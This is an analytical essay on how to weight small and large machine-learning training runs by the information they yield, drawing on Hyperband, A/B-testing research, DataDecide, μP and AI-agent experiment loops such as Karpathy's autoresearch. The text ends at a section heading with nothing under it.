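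Rainforth and colleagues show that the information gains from successive steps do sum to the gain from the whole experiment if each is calculated from what the researcher knew just before that step. In the example with misranking, the first three small runs yield 0.278, 0.099 and 0.066 bits, which sum to 0.443. The three runs should therefore get different weights even though they are identical jobs, and those weights can't be calculated from a log that records only compute.

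The sum works only if the researcher updates her beliefs about everything uncertain, including which recipe is better at small size. Suppose she forgets about misranking and treats every small run as an independent test with 80% accuracy. After five results that favour the same recipe, she will be 99.9% sure that it is better, although the correct probability is 90%.

Runs in a sweep can also give more information together than separately. If there were no earlier results for the standard recipe, researchers would learn almost nothing about which recipe was better from running only one, and nearly all the information would come from the second run. The same is true when researchers fit a curve to predict how a model improves with size, because one point doesn't determine a slope.

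### The case for weighting by compute

There is a good economic argument for using total compute as a guide to how much developers learn, even though the examples so far make it look like a poor one. The argument starts from the fact that developers choose their runs deliberately.

Suppose a developer has a fixed number of GPU-hours and divides them between small and large runs as well as it can. If its last large run taught it less than another 5,000 small runs would have, it should have skipped the large run and done the small ones, since they cost the same. If the large run taught it more, it should do more large runs and fewer small ones. A developer that allocates well keeps making such swaps until none of them helps. At that point, the last GPU-hour is equally valuable in every kind of run:

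value of one more run of size c = λ × c

Here λ is the value of one more GPU-hour. Because λ is the same for all runs, the value of an additional run is proportional to its compute, which means α = 1. The same logic applies to the size of a single test. *The A/B Testing Problem with Gaussian Priors*, a paper on product tests, models a firm that pays a constant cost for each unit of data. The firm does best by collecting data until the last unit is worth what it costs.

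The two-recipe example with misranking shows how this can be compatible with an α of 0.11. The first small run yields 0.028 bits per GPU-hour. A large run done after many small ones adds about 0.30 bits, or 0.000006 bits per GPU-hour. The researcher should therefore keep doing small runs until their yield per GPU-hour falls to that level, at about the seventeenth run. That run yields roughly 1/5,000 as much information as the large run and uses roughly 1/5,000 as much compute.

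But the seventeen small runs together provide 0.53 of the total 0.83 bits, using 170 of the 50,170 GPU-hours. Compute weights are right for the seventeenth small run but wrong by a factor of thousands for the first. They therefore work well for judging a small change in the number of runs, but much less well for comparing two quarters if AI tools have multiplied the number of runs of one kind by eight.

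The argument also takes λ as given, although λ rises if AI tools help researchers pick better questions.

Three practical conditions could break the link between compute and value even for the last run.

The first problem is how developers ration chips. If each team gets a fixed quota, one team may have more chips than it can use well while another waits weeks for a thousand connected chips. A GPU-hour is then worth more to the second team, so its large runs should get more weight than they would based on compute alone. If managers instead reserve too many chips for a favourite large project, its runs should get less. A general shortage doesn't cause this problem, because it raises λ equally for every run.

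Labour costs also matter, because a developer that allocates well compares a run's value with its full cost. With the invented labour costs used earlier to build a price index, a small run costs $320 and a large one $120,000 before AI tools arrive. The large run costs 375 times as much, which corresponds to α = 0.70. With the tools, the small run costs $50 and the large one $115,000, so α rises to 0.91.

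A shortage of chips also changes these figures. If a GPU-hour rents for $2 but the developer can't get any more, an extra hour might be worth $6 to it. Valuing compute at $6 per GPU-hour raises the pre-tools exponent from 0.70 to 0.80. The developer should use that internal value in its weights, although outsiders can see only the rental price.

Good allocation is the hardest condition to meet, because researchers have to guess what a run will teach them before they do it, and habits about experiment size can persist for years. Compute is probably least reliable as a measure of information just after a developer adopts AI tools, when the cost of small runs has changed but budgets and approval rules have not. If agents start thousands of runs without anyone asking whether the last one was worthwhile, the amount of compute it used doesn't show how much anyone learned from it.

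### How search methods divide compute between short and long runs

Some researchers have replaced this guesswork with explicit rules for dividing compute. Many of these rules come from the search for good hyperparameters, the settings, such as the learning rate, that researchers fix before training starts.

Li, Jamieson and colleagues (2016), in *Hyperband*, built their method on an older one called successive halving. It starts by training many configurations (combinations of settings) for a short time. It then drops the worst ones, trains the rest for longer, and repeats until one is left. Despite the name, Hyperband normally keeps the best third at each stage and triples the length of training. In an example with a small network that recognises handwritten digits, one unit of compute was one pass through the training data, and the longest run was 81 units:

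| Length of each run (units) | Runs in the most aggressive plan | Compute used | Runs in all five plans | Compute used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 |
| 3 | 27 | 81 | 54 | 162 |
| 9 | 9 | 81 | 27 | 243 |
| 27 | 3 | 81 | 15 | 405 |
| 81 | 1 | 81 | 10 | 810 |

In the most aggressive plan, every stage uses the same compute. Anyone who thinks the stages are equally useful is in effect using α = 1. In a raw count, the first stage would make up two thirds of the total.

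Hyperband uses five plans because nobody knows in advance how long a bad configuration must train before it can be identified. Suppose two configurations will end up with error rates two percentage points apart. A researcher can be certain which is better once both partial results are sure to be within one point of their final values. She needs longer runs if the final error rates are closer or the partial results converge slowly. The plans therefore range from starting 81 configurations with one unit each to training five configurations to the end. Across all the plans, full-length runs make up 5% of the runs and use 48% of the compute.

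The best balance between short and long runs varied between tasks, even for one kind of question in one family of models. For the handwritten digits, the best plan was the second most aggressive, which starts 27 configurations with three units each. When Li and colleagues tuned a larger network on three sets of images, the most aggressive plan was far better than every other method on two of them and nearly tied for first on the third.

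Hyperband was over 20 times as fast as random search on those three image sets. Its first answer, which took the compute of five full-length runs, was often as good as what other methods found after fifty. A team that switched to Hyperband and stopped at the same quality could therefore use a tenth of the compute, and its research would appear ten times slower if measured by total compute.

This evidence has two limits. *DEHB* (2021) points out that Hyperband picks configurations at random, so methods that learn from earlier results can overtake it in a long search. More importantly for weighting experiments, each short run in these tests was the start of a longer run of the same training job. The tests didn't compare a short run of a large model with a complete run of a small one, and the short run may be a better guide to the large model.

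Multi-fidelity Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model of how closely the results of low-compute trials follow those of full ones. Its information-based form then picks the trial expected to yield the most information about the best full-scale settings per unit of compute. Li and colleagues describe two methods of this kind. One, by Swersky and co-authors, models how results on related tasks correlate. The other, by Klein and co-authors, models how results on part of a dataset relate to results on all of it. Li and colleagues object that the first method needs someone to supply the low-compute tasks, and that nobody knows beforehand which ones will be informative.

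In the two-recipe example, a rule that maximizes expected information per GPU-hour would choose about seventeen small runs and then the large one, provided its statistical model allowed for small runs systematically misranking the recipes. If the model assumed that small runs err only by chance, the rule would never choose the large run, because another small one would always be expected to yield more information per GPU-hour. Even a method designed to assess how informative small runs are needs some large runs for comparison.

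### Information and its value for a decision

Lindley's measure gives equal weight to a bit about an important choice and a bit about a trivial one. If one recipe would save a developer 20% of its training compute and another 0.1%, the developer would much rather know about the first.

Let D be the benefit of using the better recipe instead of the worse one. Without a run, a researcher who thinks either recipe is equally likely to be better picks the right one half the time. A run with accuracy p raises that chance to p, so it is worth (p − 0.5) × D. The small run is worth 0.30D and the large run 0.45D. By this measure, the large run should count 1.5 times as much, which gives an α of about 0.05.

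A second small run yields about 0.10 bits but does not improve the researcher's decision. If it agrees with the first run, she makes the same choice as before. If it disagrees, the evidence is balanced, and she may as well keep that choice. Her accuracy is 0.8 with or without the second run, and she would need a third run for the later results to outvote the first.

Now suppose she is already 90% sure that the standard recipe is better, perhaps because it has worked for years. A small run that favours the new recipe raises her probability that it is better from 10% to 31%, which isn't enough to make her switch, but a large run raises it to 68%, which is enough. The small run is therefore worth nothing and the large run is worth 0.05D, so no value of α can describe the ratio between them.

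Statisticians have not settled how to treat this difference. Ginebra (2007), in *On the Measure of the Information in a Statistical Experiment*, writes that there seems to be no universal agreement on what counts as a valid measure of information. DeGroot, in *Changes in Utility as Information*, argues that measures based on a decision-maker's goals differ less from purely probabilistic ones than they first appear to. The practical difference is large for a developer, because most of its experiments help it choose what to put in the next model.

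The most useful evidence comes from product tests at internet companies. In an A/B test, a firm shows some users a changed version of its product and compares them with users who see the original. Firms usually decide whether to adopt the change by checking whether the difference is statistically significant. In *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* (2024), work done largely at Netflix, Sudijono, Ejdemyr and colleagues warn that significance testing doesn't account for the size of the effect or what the firm loses by passing over other ideas.

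Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *A/B Testing with Fat Tails*, asked whether a firm with a limited number of users should run a few large tests or many small ones. They concluded that it should run a few large tests if most of the total gain comes from typical ideas with modest effects. If most of the gain comes from rare, very large successes, the firm should test more ideas with fewer users each, since even a small test will detect a huge effect.

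Their model also yields something close to a weight exponent. In *A/B Testing* (2018), an earlier version of the paper, they assume that the chance of an idea having an effect larger than x falls in proportion to x^−k once x is large. The smaller k is, the more common extreme successes are. They then reason as follows:

1. A test with n users has a typical error proportional to 1/√n.
2. The firm adopts only ideas whose measured effect is several times that error, so it catches the real effects above a threshold that is also proportional to 1/√n.
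3. The total gain from effects above a threshold x is proportional to x^−(k−1).
4. Putting the threshold from step 2 in place of x makes the value of a small test proportional to n^((k−1)/2).

So (k − 1)/2 corresponds to α, with users in place of compute. At k = 3 the exponent is 1, and a test's value is proportional to its number of users. When k is above 3, halving the number of users more than halves the test's value, so the firm should choose a few ideas and test them thoroughly. The firm should test every idea it has when k is below 3, because a test with half the users keeps more than half its value.

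Azevedo and colleagues estimated k from about 1,505 tests on Microsoft's search engine, Bing, and found that it lay between 1 and 2, which puts the exponent between 0 and 0.5. They concluded that the average Bing test, with about 20 million users, was larger than necessary, and that running more, smaller tests would have increased the gains. Bing had run tests for years and had detailed data on each, yet it still seems to have allocated its users poorly, which is evidence against the assumption behind compute weights.

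It is much less clear whether the same exponent holds for machine learning. Azevedo and colleagues warn against extending their results even to newer software products. The formula is also valid only for small tests, because the value of extra users falls quickly once a test is very precise. A faulty test can also produce a huge false effect, which makes real successes look more extreme than they are. The researchers tried to limit this problem by studying a narrow, well-measured part of Bing.

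A small A/B test gives a noisy estimate of the same effect that a large test would measure, so adding users makes the estimate more precise. But a small training run may measure a different effect from the one at full size. If most progress in AI comes from a few very good ideas, and those ideas stand out in small models, many small runs are a sensible strategy and a low α is reasonable. If the best ideas work only in large models, no number of small runs will find them.

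### Information per unit of cost in chemistry laboratories

Chemists have a similar counting problem with self-driving laboratories, in which software chooses experiments and robots carry them out. NC State describes seven proposed metrics for these laboratories, including throughput, the time a system needs for one experiment. Throughput has the same weakness as a raw count of training runs.

*Return on Experiment* (2026) proposes dividing what a laboratory learns by what it spends:

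return on experiment = ΔI / C

Here ΔI is the improvement in the predictions of a statistical model of the chemistry. The paper allows it to be measured as a fall in the variance of the predictions, a fall in their entropy, or a better score at predicting results not used to fit the model. C is the audited cost, which covers time, reagents, money and environmental impact as well as computing. A laboratory can report each of these separately or combine them using stated weights.

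An advantage of this metric is that failed experiments can count. A reaction that fails under some conditions doesn't raise the best yield so far, but it may improve the model's predictions a lot. A training run that rules out a promising recipe is valuable for the same reason.

The evidence for the metric is limited so far. The paper is a preprint that hasn't been peer reviewed, and its illustrative applications show that the metric can distinguish strategies that look alike on a single conventional measure. It doesn't establish that laboratories with a higher return go on to make more discoveries.

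The paper also requires laboratories to report calibration, meaning how well the model's stated probabilities match what happens. In the two-recipe example, the researcher who forgot about misranking was 99.9% sure after five small runs agreed, so her stated probabilities implied that her entropy had fallen by 0.99 bits. We can check this by scoring her prediction with the logarithm of the probability she gave to the recipe that proves better at full size. Compared with a coin toss, she gains almost 1 bit each of the nine times in ten she is right and loses 9 bits the one time she is wrong, so her average improvement is about zero. If she had said 90%, it would have been 0.53 bits, which is the ceiling for small runs. The two figures match because, as *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) sets out, the expected improvement in this score equals Lindley's information gain when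 the probabilities are correct.

A developer could apply the scoring method to its own experiments. Before each large run, researchers would write down the probability of each outcome, once without the results of the small runs and once with them. The average improvement in score would show how much the small runs had taught them about large models. A reliable average would require many large runs, though, and few developers do enough of them on comparable questions.

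Even an accurate ratio can mislead if a developer reports it alone. The first small run in the two-recipe example yields about 2,000 times as much information per GPU-hour as the large run would if done first. A developer could therefore maximise its information per GPU-hour by doing one small run on each question and never settling any of them. It would also need to publish the total information gained, which would require knowing how often the rankings from its small runs are wrong at full size.

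## Trials of how well small training runs predict large ones

To measure how often small runs pick the better recipe, researchers have to train a large model with every recipe, including those the small runs rejected, because a rejected recipe might have done better at large scale. That costs too much for ordinary development, so the evidence comes from controlled trials, whose largest models usually have about 1 billion parameters.

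### Choosing between datasets

For *DataDecide* (2025), Magnusson, Tai and colleagues trained models on 25 datasets at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. The datasets were well-known collections of text, such as C4 and FineWeb, and variants that filtered out low-quality pages, removed duplicates, dropped a source such as code, or mixed two collections. The researchers trained each combination of dataset and size with three random seeds (numbers that determine a model's starting parameters and the order of its training data), producing 1,050 models. Each model had about 100 training tokens per parameter, five times Chinchilla's ratio, because developers often train small models for longer to make them good while still costing little to use.

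They then scored the models on ten multiple-choice benchmarks and averaged the three 1-billion-parameter runs on each dataset to get a reference ranking. For each of the 300 possible pairs of the 25 datasets, they checked whether a smaller model favoured the same dataset as the large ones did. Models with 150 million parameters were right about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. At six operations per parameter per token, each of those small runs used 1.9% of the compute of a 1-billion-parameter run.

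On average, accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of compute, but benchmarks differed widely. On ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, small models gave reliable rankings with 100,000 times less compute than the target models. On HellaSwag, where the model chooses the most plausible continuation of a passage, the smallest models gave no useful ranking, and accuracy began to rise only above a certain amount of compute. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, rankings were no better than chance unless they came from partly trained versions of the target models.

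The scoring method also affected how well small models predicted large ones. Accuracy records only whether a model gives the right answer the highest probability. Magnusson and colleagues also tried scoring small models by the probability they gave the right answer, which can rise long before that answer ranks first. With this change, runs using 0.01% of the target compute (about that of their 10-million-parameter model) correctly predicted which of two large models would be more accurate for more than 80% of pairs on several benchmarks, including HellaSwag and two tests of code writing.

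The tests of Hyperband didn't show whether a short run of a large model is a better guide than a complete run of a small one. In this trial, the two were about equally good for choosing data when they used the same compute. The trial also tested eight ways of fitting a curve through runs at several sizes and extending it to the target. None worked better than using the same compute for runs of a single size. A developer that fitted curves would therefore report several times as many runs without making better choices, at least on these datasets.

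### The exponent that these accuracies imply

As in the two-recipe example, an accuracy of 80% gives 0.28 bits if one dataset already has results at every size and a comparison takes only one new run. The GPU-hours below assume H100 chips at 25% utilisation:

| Run | Share of target compute | GPU-hours | Accuracy | Bits per run | Bits per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 10 million parameters, scored by probability, on the benchmarks where this works | 0.01% | 0.08 | just over 80% | 0.28 | 3.5 |
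| 150 million parameters, scored by accuracy, average of ten benchmarks | 1.9% | 15 | about 80% | 0.28 | 0.018 |
| 1 billion parameters | 100% | 790 | 100% at most | 1 at most | 0.0013 at most |

The real GPU-hours were probably higher than estimated. Magnusson and colleagues report about 820,000 H100 hours for the whole project, while the same assumptions give about 99,000 for the models they describe. An error by the same factor at every model size would not affect the exponent, which depends only on the ratio between sizes. But if the small models ran less efficiently than the large ones, the ratio in GPU-hours would be smaller than the ratio in FLOP.

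The 1-billion-parameter run takes 52 times the compute of the 150-million-parameter run and yields at most 3.6 times the information. This implies an α of at most 0.32.

One reason to think the true figure is lower is that a single large run doesn't reliably identify the better dataset. For some datasets, the standard deviation of scores between seeds was as high as 2 percentage points on most benchmarks, even at the largest size. If one large run picks the better dataset 95% of the time, α falls to 0.24, and at 90% it falls to 0.16.

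The other reason is that 80% is an average over easy and hard pairs. Suppose the small run is always right for 60% of pairs and no better than a coin toss for the rest, and the researcher can tell which are which from the size of the gap. Her accuracy is still 80%, but the small run gives her 0.6 bits per pair on average instead of 0.28, and α is at most 0.13.

With probability scoring, the exponent between 0.01% of the target compute and the full target is at most 0.14. On the benchmarks where this scoring works best, the exponent between the 10-million and 150-million-parameter models is close to zero, because accuracy hardly changes with model size. A comparison on those benchmarks would take about 200 times as much compute with the larger model and give an equally reliable answer.

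Adding up the bits from different pairs would overcount the information, because a researcher who knows that A beats B and B beats C also knows that A beats C. A complete ranking of 25 datasets decides 300 pairs but contains only 84 bits.

### Which benchmarks let small runs decide

*Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) analysed the same models on 30 benchmarks to explain why small runs predict large ones on some benchmarks and not on others. It defines a benchmark's signal as the gap between the best and worst models' scores, divided by the average score, and its noise as how much one model's score varies between the last few saved versions in a training run, again relative to the average.

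The ratio between the spread of a benchmark's scores across datasets and the benchmark's noise explained about 63% of the variation between benchmarks in how often small models ranked datasets correctly. Neither the spread nor the noise alone was a good predictor. A little noise can change the ranking if every dataset gives nearly the same score, but a noisy benchmark can still be useful if the scores are far apart.

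Heineman and colleagues also compared each benchmark's usual score with a measure called bits per byte, which is lower when a model assigns a higher probability to the correct answer. (These bits measure the length of a compressed text and have nothing to do with information gain.) The table shows how often the 150-million-parameter models ranked a pair of datasets in the same order as the 1-billion-parameter models. The exponents are upper limits, because they assume that the large run settles the question:

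| Benchmark | Pairs correct, usual score | Highest α | Pairs correct, bits per byte | Highest α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy (science) | 93.0% | 0.12 | 93.0% | 0.12 |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 89.0% | 0.18 | 92.0% | 0.13 |
| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 74.3% | 0.44 | 95.3% | 0.08 |
| HumanEval (writing code) | 74.3% | 0.44 | 95.7% | 0.07 |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 55.0% | 1.25 | 80.0% | 0.32 |
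| Minerva MATH (mathematics) | 51.0% | 2.1 | 90.0% | 0.16 |

The two model sizes are the same in every row, yet the highest possible α ranges from less than 0.1 to about 2. An exponent above 1 means that the large run yields more information per GPU-hour than the small one, so small runs would waste compute even though each uses little. But the true exponent for mathematics is probably well below 2.1, because the usual maths score is also very noisy at 1 billion parameters, so a large run may not yield much information either.

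The improvement in the maths row is less useful than it looks, because both the small and the large models are scored in bits per byte. A small run predicts which large model will give correct solutions a higher probability, but a developer usually wants to know which will solve more problems. On two maths benchmarks, Magnusson and colleagues found that small models' probability scores predicted the large models' accuracy at close to chance. The predictions ranked more than 80% of pairs correctly only when the large models were scored by probability too. On code, small models' probability scores did predict the large models' usual scores.

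Two other changes made small runs slightly more reliable without requiring more training. Using only the 16 MMLU subjects with the best signal-to-noise ratio raised ranking accuracy by 2.6 percentage points, even though the test became shorter. Averaging the scores of the last few saved versions of each model, instead of using only the final one, added 2.4 points on the average of all 30 benchmarks.

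Some benchmarks also become more informative as models grow, while others become less so. On a 500-question version of Minerva MATH, the signal-to-noise ratio rose from 0.9 for models with about 1.5 billion parameters to 4.5 at 7 billion. On SocialIQA, it fell from 8.7 at 1.5 billion to 2.0 at 32 billion, probably because the larger models all did well. An exponent estimated from one generation of models may therefore be wrong for the next.

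### How the learning rate can reverse a ranking

Researchers usually compare datasets by training the same small model on each with identical settings. But before the large run, a developer tunes the settings for the chosen dataset. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, found that this difference can make the comparison unreliable.

In one trial, researchers trained 125-million-parameter models on a dataset called DCLM and on a version of it with stricter removal of duplicates. DCLM gave the better model at one common learning rate, but the stricter version did at a slightly higher one. A small run at a single learning rate therefore showed only which dataset was better at that rate, while the developer wanted to know which would be better after tuning.

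A simplified version of their explanation considers a single training step with learning rate η. The loss, a measure of the model's prediction error on test text, changes by approximately

change in loss ≈ −η × a + ½ × η² × b

Here a measures how well the training data pushes the model in a direction that helps on the test text, and b measures how much the step overshoots because of the loss's curvature. Suppose dataset A has a = 1.0 and b = 4, and dataset B has a = 0.9 and b = 2. At η = 0.01, A looks better because it reduces the loss by 0.0098, compared with 0.0089 for B. At η = 0.2, B looks better because it reduces the loss by 0.14, compared with 0.12 for A. When η is very small, the second term almost disappears and the ranking depends only on a.

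Wang and colleagues therefore suggest training the small models with a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual. This produces poor models, but the researcher only needs their ranking. They proved that, for a simplified kind of neural network, the method recovers with high probability the ranking an infinitely wide network would give, if the small network is wide enough and the learning rate is low enough.

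The tests covered 23 datasets, three families of models and more than 20,000 training runs. With the usual learning rates, the correlation between the rankings from small models and those from a tuned larger model was below 0.75, where 1 means identical rankings. With learning rates below 0.0001, it was above 0.92. If the scores follow a bell curve, correlations of 0.75 and 0.92 correspond to about 78% and 88% of pairs in the right order, or 0.24 and 0.46 bits of information per comparison.

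GPT2-Large, the larger model in that test, has about six times as many parameters as GPT2-Small, the main small model, and needs about 38 times as much compute at 20 tokens per parameter. If the tuned large run settles the question, the lower learning rate reduces α from about 0.40 to about 0.21. A researcher could also have dealt with the problem by tuning each small model separately. Trying five learning rates per dataset would take 115 runs instead of 23, so the less efficient method would have five times the raw run count.

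Wang and colleagues criticise the earlier dataset trial for using fixed settings, since even its 1-billion-parameter ranking might change after tuning. The objection is fair because the 80% figure measures how well small and large models agree under those settings, rather than how often a developer would end up with the better dataset. Their own target models also stop at 1 billion parameters, and they studied only a single pass through the data, though developers short of good text may repeat it.

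### Settings that carry over from small models to large ones

Small runs are most useful when theory predicts how results change with size. The best example is maximal update parametrisation (μP), a set of rules for scaling a model's starting parameters and learning rates with its width (the number of values each layer passes to the next).

Without such rules, the best learning rate shifts as a model gets wider. *Tensor Programs V* (2022), which introduced this use of μP, attributes the shift to an imbalance between layers, in which training makes the values inside a wide model grow too large.

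To see why, consider a value in one layer that is the sum of contributions from N values in the layer before. Adam, the most common method of adjusting parameters, changes each parameter by roughly the learning rate, whatever the width. These changes tend to push the sum in the same direction, so it changes in proportion to N times the learning rate. The same learning rate therefore has about 16 times the effect in a model 16 times as wide, and dividing it by 16 for these layers restores the original effect.

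Under μP, a developer can find the best learning rate with many runs of a narrow model and calculate the value for a wide one. If a model of width 256 does best at 0.01, the corresponding layers of a model of width 4,096 should use 0.01 ÷ 16, or about 0.0006. *Sparse maximal update parameterization* (2024) lists the settings whose best values stay the same as width grows, once μP's rules have made such conversions: the learning rate, its schedule, the spread of the starting parameters and certain multipliers inside the model.

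For these settings, α should be close to zero. Suppose a learning-rate sweep on the earlier 150-million-parameter model gave 90% as much information as the same sweep at 100 billion parameters, which takes 444,000 times the compute. Then α would be 0.008. Running the sweep at the larger size would greatly increase the compute-weighted count but give only about 11% more information.

However, μP doesn't cover every setting or every kind of scaling. The original theory covered width, and later work extended it to depth (the number of layers) and other model designs. *u-μP* (2024), which proposes a modified version, notes that nobody had shown good transfer for all the settings in common use. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites recent research finding that μP works mainly in the early stages of training. To make it work for longer, researchers also need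 to adjust weight decay, which steadily shrinks the parameters during training. A learning rate chosen from a small run that stops early could therefore be wrong for most of a long run.

Some problems appear only when researchers train the large model. *YuLan-Mini* (2024), which describes an open language model, reports that settings that worked well for a 50-million-parameter model still led to unstable training at the target size. The team then applied μP and searched for settings again on small models.

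Even where μP works, it only adjusts settings for a model researchers have already decided to build. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) describes μP's guarantee as consistent improvement when the same model becomes wider. μP doesn't guarantee that the dataset or design that does better in small runs will also do better in large ones.

### Improvements that grow with scale

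Changes to a model's design are harder to test in small models, because a change may help far more at one size than at another. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measured this for the main advances in language models since 2012. If a new method reaches a given loss with a tenth of the compute the old one needs, its gain is 10.

The first experiments were ablations on a small Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Each changed one component, such as the activation functions (simple calculations inside each layer), the method for representing word order, the method for rescaling internal values, or the optimiser, which adjusts the parameters. Most changes had a gain below 2, and several made almost no difference.

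Multiplying the separately measured gains, including the one from replacing an older design called an LSTM, gave a total gain of 21.7, but the measured gain with all the changes together was 7.9. A developer that ran only the separate ablations would have several experiments to report but would overestimate the combined effect of the changes almost threefold.

They then compared three designs at a range of sizes: an LSTM, a modern Transformer, and a Transformer with four of its components changed back to older versions. The two Transformers improved with compute at nearly the same rate, so the newer components gave about the same gain at every size tested. The gap between the LSTM and the modern Transformer widened as compute increased. The modern Transformer's gain over the LSTM was 7.9 at a high loss, which even tiny models can reach, and 29 at a lower one.

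All the Transformers had between 1.6 and 29 million parameters. When Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, the switch from LSTMs to early Transformers alone gave a 352-fold gain. At 20 tokens per parameter, their largest model would have taken about 10^17 FLOP, so the extrapolation spans five orders of magnitude. Changing the estimated difference in slopes by a quarter in either direction alters the figure, but the switch to Transformers and the later move to Chinchilla's balance of parameters and data still account for most of the total gain.

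The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage. Researchers have spent much more time learning how to scale Transformers than LSTMs, and Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings could narrow the gap. By contrast, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) analyzed published results for many models and found that changes in the rate of improvement with scale had contributed very little. But models in such datasets tend to get larger as methods improve, which makes it hard to separate the effect of size from the effect of better methods. A controlled comparison avoids this problem, so it is better evidence that the gain grows with size, although the value of 352 is much less certain.

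Even the tiny models correctly favoured the Transformer, so a small run would deserve nearly full weight if developers only needed to know which design is better. But they also need to know how much better it is, because adopting a new design may require months of rebuilding software. A measured gain of 8 could easily justify a different decision from a gain of 352. No single small run can reveal this difference, because researchers need runs of at least two sizes to see whether the gain is growing.

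The Chinchilla result shows that small runs can also lead to the wrong scaling rule. The earlier rule, from 2020, gave more of any extra compute to parameters and less to data than Chinchilla's rule does. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the two rules perform similarly at the sizes tested in 2020, but that the difference then grows until Chinchilla's rule has a gain of 3.7 at the 2023 budget. Later researchers traced the error to the small size of the models, the omission of their embedding tables from the parameter count, and a fixed warm-up period at the start of training. Repeating the same runs would have reproduced these errors, so the limit on what researchers can learn from small runs applies here too.

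Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that a new method could make small models worse and large ones better, but they don't demonstrate a case. Such a method would be the strongest reason to run large experiments, and a developer that always tests ideas on small models first would probably never discover it.

### Exponents for different kinds of question

A single exponent for all experiments can't fit this evidence. The ranges for datasets below follow from measured accuracies, and the others are rough judgements from the same trials:

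| Kind of question | Reasonable α |
|---|---|
| Which learning rate or similar setting is best, when μP works | close to 0 |
| Whether a small component helps, if its gain is the same at every size and clearly larger than the noise | close to 0 |
| Which dataset is better, on benchmarks where small models already differ clearly | 0.1 to 0.3 |
| Which dataset is better for a skill that small models barely have | 0.5 to 1, or higher |
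| Whether training stays stable at the target size | 1 or higher |
| How much a new design will gain at the target size | none for single runs; judge the set of sizes together |

A developer could apply these only if its researchers labelled each experiment by the kind of question it was meant to answer. It would then be better to publish a separate speed-up for each kind than to add them together, because a learning-rate sweep and a test of a new design cannot replace each other.

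Even the better-supported exponents for choosing data come from models far below the frontier. Heineman and colleagues went further in one test, using models of up to 3.2 billion parameters to predict the scores of OLMo 2 13B, whose training took about 550 times the compute of the 1-billion-parameter runs. The error was 0.3 percentage points on HellaSwag and 8.4 on ARC Challenge, a harder set of science questions. But they predicted the scores of only one finished model and didn't test whether small runs could be used to choose between recipes at that size.

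Even at the low end of Epoch AI's estimate, GPT-4.5's final run took over 100,000 times as many GPU-hours as the 1-billion-parameter run in the first table and about 5.6 million times as many as the 150-million-parameter one. If α stayed at 0.32 over that range, GPT-4.5's run would yield about 140 times as much information as the 150-million-parameter run. A run can yield at most 1 bit about which of two datasets is better, so the smaller run would yield at most 0.007 bits, enough to pick the right dataset only 55% of the time. If small runs still gave the right answer 80% of the time, α would be at most 0.08. To find out which is closer to the truth, a developer would have to retrain a frontier-scale model on datasets it had rejected based on small runs.

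## Experiments run by AI agents, counted and costed

AI agents, meaning language models that write code, run it and act on the results, can now do hundreds of small training runs without supervision. In a few public cases, the number of runs, the compute and the improvement are all known, so it is possible to check how much a large number of runs achieved.

### autoresearch on one GPU

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy released *autoresearch*, a small program in which an AI agent tries to improve a small language model. The agent edits a single file containing the model's design and training code, trains the model for five minutes on one GPU, and measures its error, in bits per byte, on text not used for training. It keeps the change if the error has fallen and undoes it otherwise, then tries another. Karpathy (2026) estimates about 12 runs an hour, or 100 overnight.

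Every run takes five minutes on one chip, so the weight exponent α does not affect the comparison of two such searches in GPU-hours. If one search has ten times as many runs as the other, its W(α) is ten times as large at every α.

Five-minute training runs can still use very different amounts of compute. Red Hat (2026), a software company that repeated the exercise, ran the unmodified code for five minutes on two kinds of chip. An H100 completed 943 training steps and an older A100 completed 384, and the model trained on the A100 had 11% higher error. That difference in error is almost five times the improvement the agent later found.

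Red Hat's agent worked for more than 20 hours on one H100. It did 198 runs, kept 29 changes and reduced the error by 2.3%. Some of what it learned was specific to the five-minute limit. For instance, smaller batches of text allowed more training steps in that time, which consistently beat using a larger model. A developer with weeks to train would face a different trade-off.

Karpathy also did a larger search with a private version of the tool. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. It worked on a 12-layer model from *nanochat* (Karpathy, 2025), a code base for training small chat models. Karpathy then applied the changes to a 24-layer model. nanochat's *Leaderboard* shows that the time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell 11%, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours on eight H100s.

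This is reasonable evidence that the gain held on a larger model, because Karpathy trained the new recipe five times and its average benchmark score was well above GPT-2's. A single run would have been much weaker evidence, because scores vary between runs. When he trained the previous recipe seven times, the scores ranged from 0.251 to 0.268, and three fell short of GPT-2's 0.257. But the five runs tested all 20 changes together, so some of the changes may contribute nothing.

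The two-day search would have used 48 GPU-hours on one GPU or 384 on eight. Eight is more likely, since nanochat's instructions for training the 12-layer model use eight GPUs. Tan's *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab* also describes a nanochat search that Karpathy was running on eight H100s. The five confirmation runs were 0.7% of all the runs but, if the search used eight GPUs, took 16% of the GPU-hours. They were the only runs that showed whether the changes worked at the larger size.

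Like runs, accepted improvements are not all equal. The person behind the leaderboard entry before the agent's found a better training dataset, which cut the time from 2.76 to 2.02 hours. That one change saved 27%, more than twice as much as the agent's 20 changes combined.

Some critics told Karpathy that he had rediscovered AutoML, the older practice of automatically searching for good model designs and settings. According to Kahn, Karpathy replied that an agent is far more powerful because it can write arbitrary code and learn from earlier experiments. The agent can make changes that nobody listed in advance, but in an 83-run search that Tan reproduces, most of the 15 kept changes adjusted a setting such as the batch size or a learning rate. Ordinary search software could have done a similar number of runs to tune such settings, so the number of runs alone is poor evidence of a new research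 ability.

### Sixteen GPUs instead of one

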